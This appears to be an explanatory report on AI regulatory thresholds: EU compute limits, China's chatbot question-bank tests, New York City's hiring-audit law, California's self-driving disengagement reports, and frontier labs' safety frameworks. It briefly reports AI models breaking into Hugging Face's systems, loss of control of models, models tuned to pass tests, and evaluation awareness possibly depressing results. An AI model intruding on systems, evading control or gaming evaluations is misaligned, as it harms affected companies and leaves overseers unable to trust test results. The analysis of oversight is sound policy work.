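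Epoch AI attributes the drop to post-training, the work a developer does on a model after pre-training. Much of the recent progress in post-training comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

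Suppose a developer once needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^23 of post-training to reach some dangerous ability. With the newer methods, it would need 5 × 10^24 of pre-training and the same amount of post-training, for a total of 5.5 × 10^24. The total for the same ability would fall from about five times the EU's threshold to about half of it. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

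These figures also pose a problem for the EU's rule on modified models. In the example, post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training but has the same effect as increasing pre-training compute tenfold. A company that did this to another developer's model would stay well below the one-third criterion. The Commission could still treat the change as significant, since the criterion is only indicative, but it would first have to learn of the change.

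This gap may be temporary. Epoch AI expected post-training to soon become a large part of total training compute, after which further growth in it would noticeably raise the total. It also expected that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count, though, because the model generates many attempted answers and a regulator has to decide whether to include the compute used for answers the developer discarded. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, unless a clear criterion excludes it.

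Training compute doesn't include the computation used to run a model after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations. If the model first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as many operations and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute is unchanged. A user with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than one would expect from the training compute its developer declared.

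In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the training compute total depends heavily on what the regulator counts. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by Llama 3.1 405B.

| What the regulator counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The small model's own training | 7 × 10^23 |
| The above, plus generating the trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^24 |
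| The above, plus training the large model | 4 × 10^25 |

Only the last method puts the small model above the EU's threshold. It would also put many harmless small models above it, since developers commonly train on text from larger ones. Epoch AI raises the same question about synthetic data but doesn't answer it. Technology's Legal Edge reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. That classification brings only the basic duties.

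More training compute does not always make a model more capable. Epoch AI observes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used over three times the training compute of GPT-4 without clearly beating the best rival models, most of which had used less than Behemoth. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the threshold as undermined by efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning in February 2025, six months before the duties that depend on it began to apply.

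### Whether developers stay just under the line

There is no good public evidence that a developer has held a model just below a legal threshold. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to better returns on post-training and to competition, especially from Anthropic's stronger coding models, and does not mention regulation. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are at about a third and a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold, respectively. A company trying to build the largest model it could without triggering the presumption would have stopped much closer to the threshold.

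Three or four models are too few to show whether developers are deliberately staying below 10^25. If they were, a chart of all recent models would show an unusual number at around 9 × 10^24 and a gap just above 10^25. That chart would require reliable figures from companies, and most don't publish them. A developer near the line might also be able to stay below it without changing its training, because the total can depend heavily on what is counted, as the distillation example shows.

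### The case for a crude first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable way for regulators to pick out the general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reach a similar conclusion. Training compute rises roughly with capability and is known before release, and outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially verify it without seeing a company's secrets. Because large runs are expensive, a compute threshold also falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

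Regulators also have to decide which developers must run a biology test before there are any test results. On this view, the failures above are tolerable as long as models that cross the compute threshold are examined more closely and that examination determines the safeguards. The developer of a wrongly included model then has to submit a notification and run some evaluations, and the EU lets it object.

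The defence is weaker for models that the filter misses. Nobody has to examine a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP unless an official or an expert on the Scientific Panel raises a concern about it. How often the filter misses a dangerous model depends on how closely hazard still follows compute. Even Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, and they say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

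The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, but were divided on the role of training compute. The survey ran from August to October 2024, just as the new reasoning methods were appearing, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would think now.

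### Regulating the company instead

A legislature could avoid counting operations for each model by regulating developers above a certain size. The law would cover everything a large developer builds, including small distilled models and models it does not release. In its February 2025 article, LexisNexis mentioned developer-focused governance as one possible answer to the weaknesses of the compute threshold.

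Spending patterns support this idea. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. It also estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The flagship model OpenAI released in 2025 had a smaller training run than the previous one, so the per-model count fell in a year when a company-based measure would have risen.

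Revenue is a poor guide to hazard, though it is easy to audit. A retailer with $100 billion in sales may never have trained a model, and a well-funded laboratory with no products may have a very capable model and almost no revenue. Spending on AI research would be a better guide, but companies and regulators would have to agree on what counts as AI research, and a cheap model from a small company would still fall below the threshold.

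Coverage also depends on how a law combines its tests. California requires a large developer to meet both the compute line and the revenue line, so the revenue test can only remove companies from coverage. A rich company that trains ten models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP each does not become a large frontier developer under SB 53. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover both that company and the retailer, and it would need a further condition to exclude the retailer.

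### Models that never leave the company

The EU's compute threshold misses some models no matter where it is set. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer could train its most capable model, use it for months to write code and design experiments, and argue that the law did not yet apply.

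In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an internal-only research model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes this as a reason to examine the Act's scope, and argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the law.

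The text gives some support to both sides. The exclusion covers research before a model reaches the market, which is an odd way to describe work on a model that its developer never intends to sell. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, would exempt a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if it does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product may well count as essential. A model that only runs experiments is harder to classify, although it may be more dangerous if it can work for days with little supervision.

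The duty to notify can arise before a model has finished training, while it is still internal. The Commission may therefore learn that a model exists well before anyone has decided whether the remaining duties apply to it. The Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about AI systems that improve themselves.

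SB 53 addresses internal use directly. It applies when a model is trained, whether or not anyone releases it, and large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments. California's higher compute threshold limits the effect of these rules. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and used only inside the company falls below that threshold. It exceeds the EU's threshold fivefold, but its developer can still argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply to it.

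## Laws that prescribe the test and the pass mark

A compute threshold determines which models someone has to examine. A few governments have also prescribed the measurement itself. China sets the share of a chatbot's answers that must be acceptable. New York City makes employers publish a statistic about their hiring software but doesn't require any particular value. For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to count how often the cars, or the people in them, switched the automation off.

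### China's question banks

Companies in China that offer generative AI to the public must file with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and must include a safety assessment in the filing. The tests come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, says this document sets the criteria for the security assessment that China's interim rules on generative AI require.

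The provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out unacceptable answers. The questions have to cover 31 types of risk, including incitement to subversion, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information. The 17 types that concern "socialist core values" and discrimination need at least 50 questions each, and the other 14 need at least 20 each. Those minimums total 1,130, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. It should update the bank every month.

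The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, runs them through the model and has people judge the answers. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The provider repeats this with a sample judged by keyword matching and another judged by a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and each of these must also reach 90 per cent.

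There is also a test of refusals, because a model that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score. The provider builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which covers sensitive but legitimate subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

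*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the numbers but changes the status of several.

| Requirement | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main question bank | At least 2,000 | At least 2,000, in an appendix "for reference" |
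| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | At least 90%, in the main text |
| Samples that must reach 90% | Three of at least 1,000 (people, keywords, classifier) | Two of at least 1,000 (people, technical means), in the appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% of at least 300 | The same, in the appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% of at least 300 | The same, in the appendix |

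The pass mark is less strict than it appears. Under the 2024 document, a provider may do its own assessment, and company officers sign the report. If the model misses a requirement, the provider explains why, describes its planned response, and concludes that it has "partially met" the requirements. The document doesn't say what happens next, which leaves the decision to the officials who handle the filing, who can also use the document as a reference when making their own judgement of a service. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published English translations of both texts, says in a note to the 2025 standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

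### What a score of 90 per cent can show

A score on 1,000 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all the questions of that kind. For a model that scores 90 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.019$$

That is about 1.9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be between 88 and 92 per cent. A model with a true rate of 89 per cent should fail, but it would reach 90 per cent on a single sample about one time in six. Requiring several samples to pass makes it harder to pass by luck. If the samples are independent and every method of judging is equally strict, the same model would pass all three of the 2024 samples about once in 200 attempts, and both of the 2025 samples about once in 35.

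This arithmetic applies to a very large question bank. If a provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of exactly 2,000, the margin of error around the bank's own average shrinks to about 1.3 points, because the sample covers half the bank. The bigger uncertainty is whether the bank resembles what people actually ask. No formula covers that, because the provider wrote the questions. The provider therefore controls how hard the test is, even though the state sets the pass mark.

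An average is also a poor measure of rare and severe outputs. Suppose 80 of one model's 1,000 answers contain mild stereotypes about people from a particular region, and five of another's 1,000 contain workable instructions for making a pathogen. The first model scores 92 per cent and the second 99.5. Both pass, and the far more dangerous model scores higher. A model could also fail every question on one type of risk and still pass. If 20 of the bank's 2,000 questions concern invasions of privacy, a model that gets only those 20 wrong scores 99 per cent.

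Some failures will probably not appear in the sample. If a model produces a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 responses to questions of this kind, a sample of 1,000 responses will contain none about 90 per cent of the time. A service that handled 10 million such questions a day would produce about 1,000 catastrophic answers daily.

The test mostly measures a safeguard, namely whether the model has learned to answer or decline in the approved way. It was not designed to assess whether AI might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 document tells providers to watch for these hazards, but none of them is among the 31 types of risk that the question bank has to cover, and the list in the 2025 standard doesn't name them either.

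The 2025 standard encourages something close to tuning services to the test. One measure it suggests for safer training is a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, which the provider uses "to optimize the model" before testing it again. An assessor is supposed to look for records of this work. The standard gives this bank a different name from that of the bank used for the 90 per cent test, but its provisions on training and output testing don't require providers to keep the two sets of questions separate.

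Training a model on known failures is sensible engineering and may well teach it a general lesson, but the model may also learn only the specific questions. Testing it on questions it has never seen would help to distinguish the two, as would comparing a service's score at filing with its behavior in use. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a Chinese service. The evidence therefore shows that developers are able, and officially invited, to tune models to the test, but it does not show how much they do so or whether this makes the scores misleading.

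A passing report therefore shows that a company built the question banks, ran the samples and had its officers sign. Many countries cannot establish even this much about the chatbots their citizens use, but the report does not estimate how often users are harmed.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prescribes the statistic for a bias audit but sets no pass mark. An employer can use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

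The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, for women. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The audit reports these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

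Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this threshold. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies with the city's law by publishing the number, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The idea was that job seekers would avoid employers with bad figures, which would make employers want fairer tools.

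### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. They checked what the students found and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything.

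The students found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. In many searches, they gave up after clicking through an average of 19 pages without finding one.

The study can't show that the other 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders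 can count the employers that comply but not those that were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

One of the others said that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city had not yet brought an enforcement action. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for the people who read applications instead.

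### What the published ratios leave out

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from 13 distinct published audit reports, and only nine were below 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of those audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

The apparent conflict between the two results comes mostly from different ways of counting. The 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had the same nine-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, and the ratios were independent, about half of such reports would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Low ratios probably cluster in particular tools, so this is only a rough check. Still, it shows that the wording would matter a lot if a legislature turned the four-fifths rule into a pass mark. "No ratio below 0.8" would fail about half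 the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, while a minimum average ratio might fail hardly any.

Both sets of figures come from employers that chose to publish, and those with bad results have good reason not to. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum penalty under the city's law comes to about $547,500 a year for a continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer could reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

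Missing data can also distort the ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could change the ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the ratio would rise to 1. Under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the published ratios that could be checked this way might really lie below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28 per cent.

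The law allows audits to use test data where an employer has too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so its results did not measure the tool's behaviour. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let an audit leave out some real data, such as particular time periods, as long as it discloses the choice. Auditors also used different formulas. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the comparison is with the group with the highest selection rate, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one that did.

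### Who checks the checkers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's account of the audit.

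The state auditors worked from the same companies' material, so the gap mostly reflects how hard each team looked. The auditors counted potential breaches, which no court has ruled on. The department relied on complaints for enforcement but had received only two in two years. Candidates can't complain about being rejected by software if they never learn that it happened. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

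DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city accepted most of the recommendations. DCI sells these bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department as enforcing more aggressively across its work, with more money and staff, under Sam Levine. He came from the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner in 2026. It is too early to tell how this will affect hiring tools.

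Better enforcement would produce more audits and make missing ones easier to interpret, but the impact ratio still wouldn't measure harm. A ratio of 0.7 can come from a biased tool or from real differences between applicants, and a tool that picks badly from every group can still have a ratio of 1. The required audits also don't cover disability or age.

### California's disengagement reports

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads. Rules that took effect in 2014 required permit holders to report each year how far their cars had driven themselves and how many "disengagements" there had been. The rules set no pass mark, but journalists divided the miles by the disengagements each year and ranked the companies.

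The rules counted a disengagement when the car's self-driving mode switched off because the technology had detected a failure, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. The DMV later extended the definition to cars without a driver. Takeovers at the end of a shift or for lunch didn't count, which was reasonable because they had nothing to do with safety. But someone at the company had to decide whether safety had required each takeover.

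Google's first report, filed in December 2015, shows how much depended on that decision. The company counted 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or roughly one every 1,240 miles. It said its cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, and that it regarded the vast majority of these switches as routine. To classify the rest, engineers replayed events in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in. This may be the best method, but it makes the figure depend on the quality of the company's own simulator.

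Apple's figures for 2018 are an even clearer case. On a broad count, Apple's cars had a disengagement about every 1.1 miles, while Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported one about every 11,000 miles. Partway through the year, Apple began counting "important" disengagements separately, and its cars went about 2,000 miles between those. Most of the improvement came from the change in definition. Waymo may well have had the better cars, but nobody could tell how much better by comparing its figure with either of Apple's.

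The roads differed as well. Suppose a car needs help once every 500 miles in central San Francisco and once every 20,000 miles on a quiet suburban road. If it drives 10,000 miles in each place, it will have about 20.5 disengagements, or one every 976 miles. If the same car drives 1,000 miles in the city and 19,000 in the suburbs, it will have about three, or one every 6,780 miles. A company could also test its newest and least reliable software in another state, where the miles and failures would not appear in California's figures.

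Waymo and Cruise had some of the best numbers, but both said publicly that disengagements were a poor way to compare companies. The count could discourage caution, since a test driver who takes over early makes the company look worse than one who waits.

The reports did show that companies had filed, how many miles they had tested and, roughly, whether a company's numbers were changing while its methods stayed the same. They were much less informative about crashes. A disengagement usually means that the test driver prevented whatever was about to happen, and a car can hit someone without disengaging. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower, and in 2018 Waymo reported fewer than 1.3 million miles in California. The reports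 also covered only cars on testing permits. As companies began to carry paying passengers under separate deployment permits, a growing share of the driving that affected the public fell outside the reports.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement report with data on driving-system failures, vehicles that stop and block the road, and hard braking. These events are closer to what worries other road users, and a sensor can record hard braking without anyone at the company deciding whether it was necessary. The figures should therefore be easier to compare, although hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a car brakes to avoid a child.

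## Laws that let developers set their own thresholds

California's disengagement rules required every company to report the same kind of event but let each decide which takeovers qualified. The main laws on frontier AI let companies decide much more and then hold them to the safety frameworks they write, so each promise in a framework works like a regulation that applies to a single company.

Letting developers set their own thresholds allows a legislature to act before anyone knows the right numbers. But companies that can be fined for breaking their commitments have a reason to commit to little, or only vaguely. The EU tries to limit this by prescribing how companies must reach their decisions, while California and New York rely mostly on requiring companies to publish them.

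### The European Code, step by step

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk, mostly those above its compute threshold, to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted as part of the Code of Practice, sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, that they comply by other means.

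A signatory first lists its model's risks, drawing on five broad categories that range from public health to society as a whole. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might occur. The required risks limit how far companies can narrow what they assess. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September, but in Europe both must assess manipulation because they are signatories.

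The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It must run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and combine the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews. The estimate can be a single label such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and euros, so two signatories can describe the same risk in forms that can't be compared directly.

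The signatory must then set its acceptance criteria. For each compulsory risk, these must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and a safety margin to account for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and users who get around the safeguards. The chapter does not prescribe the size of the margin or the amount of risk a signatory may accept, but the signatory must justify both. CSET considers it critical to define the tiers in advance, because this stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A signatory can still adjust its tolerance between releases by updating its framework, as long as it records what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

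Under the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if the signatory itself finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Finally, the signatory reports to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the signatory explains why the risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It also includes the test results, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The signatory publishes only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or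 reduce systemic risk.

The Code also covers who in the company does this work. One accepted way to comply is to assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who has no responsibility for research or products. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from the Commission's digital policy department, focuses on how companies should divide these responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification.

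To enforce these rules, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against and cannot easily compare them. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is slightly overstated, since signatories must track the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and outsiders cannot ask. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

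### California and New York

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material, arises from a developer's work on a frontier model or its use or release of one, and could exceed the law's limit of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also limits how the model must be involved:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
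- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks is narrow. It might not cover an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a person is supervising the model. The EU's Code would cover the same attack if the model made it significantly easier or more damaging.

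The statute gives no figure for how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk is "material", and it doesn't require measurable tiers. A large developer must describe its approach to subjects including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of its models. The developer must review this framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the state can enforce only the developer's own thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what would count as violating them.

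SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can therefore comply even if its risk estimate turns out to be far too low. The exemption is probably unavoidable, because estimates depend so much on judgement that developers would be reluctant to publish any without it.

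The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have let the state directly challenge a company's judgment of that risk. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

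| | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four compulsory risks, the sequence of steps, measurable tiers, a report to the AI Office | Where each tier lies, how large the safety margin is, how much risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The definition of a catastrophe, the subjects of the framework, publication, fines for breaking it | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and the decision to release |
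| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with faster reporting of incidents and higher fines for repeat violations | The same matters as in California |

### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anterola and colleagues collected the wording of the three companies' thresholds from policies published between April 2025 and April 2026. In shortened form, they are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
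|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Lower: significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper: significant help to expert-backed teams, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without people | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
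| Cyber | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities. Critical: does so against many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | AI progress doubles, and automation is plausibly a major cause | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

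The lower thresholds for biology are much alike, since all concern non-experts, but the companies have reached different conclusions about their models. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 that August. In November, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its threshold. The models may have differed in ability, but the companies' criteria also differ. OpenAI's threshold depends only on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind also has to judge how much harm is likely to follow. The same model could therefore be over OpenAI's threshold and under Google DeepMind's without either company making a mistake.

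Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that Anthropic sets out tiers of risk for cyberattacks in its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which is separate from its main policy. Anthropic wrote the framework to meet its legal duties, so the law may have preserved a category that the company later dropped from its main policy. However, the tiers need not trigger the safeguards that a threshold in the main policy would.

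The differences are larger among other companies. Jackson and colleagues report that the start-up Magic set a numerical threshold, which covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find previously unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber risks, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not specified any cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues conclude that companies' thresholds are mostly not based on specific threat models.

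### From test results to a verdict

A company that wants to know whether its model has crossed a biological threshold cannot run the attack. It tests parts of the task and asks experts what the results mean for the whole. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and an attacker who fails at any essential stage fails altogether. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

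$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6$$

Here each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. If a novice has a 50 per cent chance of producing a workable plan and a 2 per cent chance of carrying it out, the overall chance of success is 1 per cent. A model that guaranteed a workable plan would double this to 2 per cent, but it couldn't raise the chance further without helping with the physical work. This is why a company can report very high scores on written biology tests and still conclude that its model adds only moderate risk.

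The reasoning can also make a model look safer than it is. If an attacker has three independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent. An assessor who considers only one will therefore underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues also cite evidence that AI tools are starting to help with laboratory work, so a model's limited effect on the physical stages may not last.

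Biology test results vary widely by stage. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22. Results for the whole process are much less striking. In Anthropic's trials, people working with Claude Opus 4 produced protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Assessors then found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Evaluation awareness could also have lowered the later result.

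Experts have to judge how a protocol's score affects an attacker's chance of success, because twice the score doesn't necessarily mean twice the chance. They can compare their judgements with decades of recorded breaches in cybersecurity, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare with. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's assessors found no single plan that the model had both greatly improved and made likely to succeed, and the company concluded that the model was below its upper threshold. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the assessors' judgement of what is likely to succeed.

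Developers consider safeguards last, and safeguards can lead them to rate a highly capable model as low risk. That rating is much more fragile than a low rating for a model that knows little biology, since one widely shared jailbreak could overturn it. The European Commission therefore requires signatories to report both the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model when its full ability is drawn out. If a developer reports only the risk with safeguards, readers can't tell whether a low rating reflects the safeguards or the model's limited ability.

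### A hypothetical calculation

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose people make 10 attempts a year at some kind of attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, so there is one success every ten years on average. A new model multiplies the chance of success by u, the uplift. The extra successes it causes each year are:

$$10 \times 0.01 \times (u - 1) = 0.1(u - 1)$$

The developer's framework sets a limit of 0.05 extra expected successes a year. The last column assumes safeguards that prevent 90 per cent of the extra successes.

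| Uplift assumed | Expected successes a year | Extra successes a year | Over the limit of 0.05? | Extra successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.12 | 0.02 | No | 0.002 |
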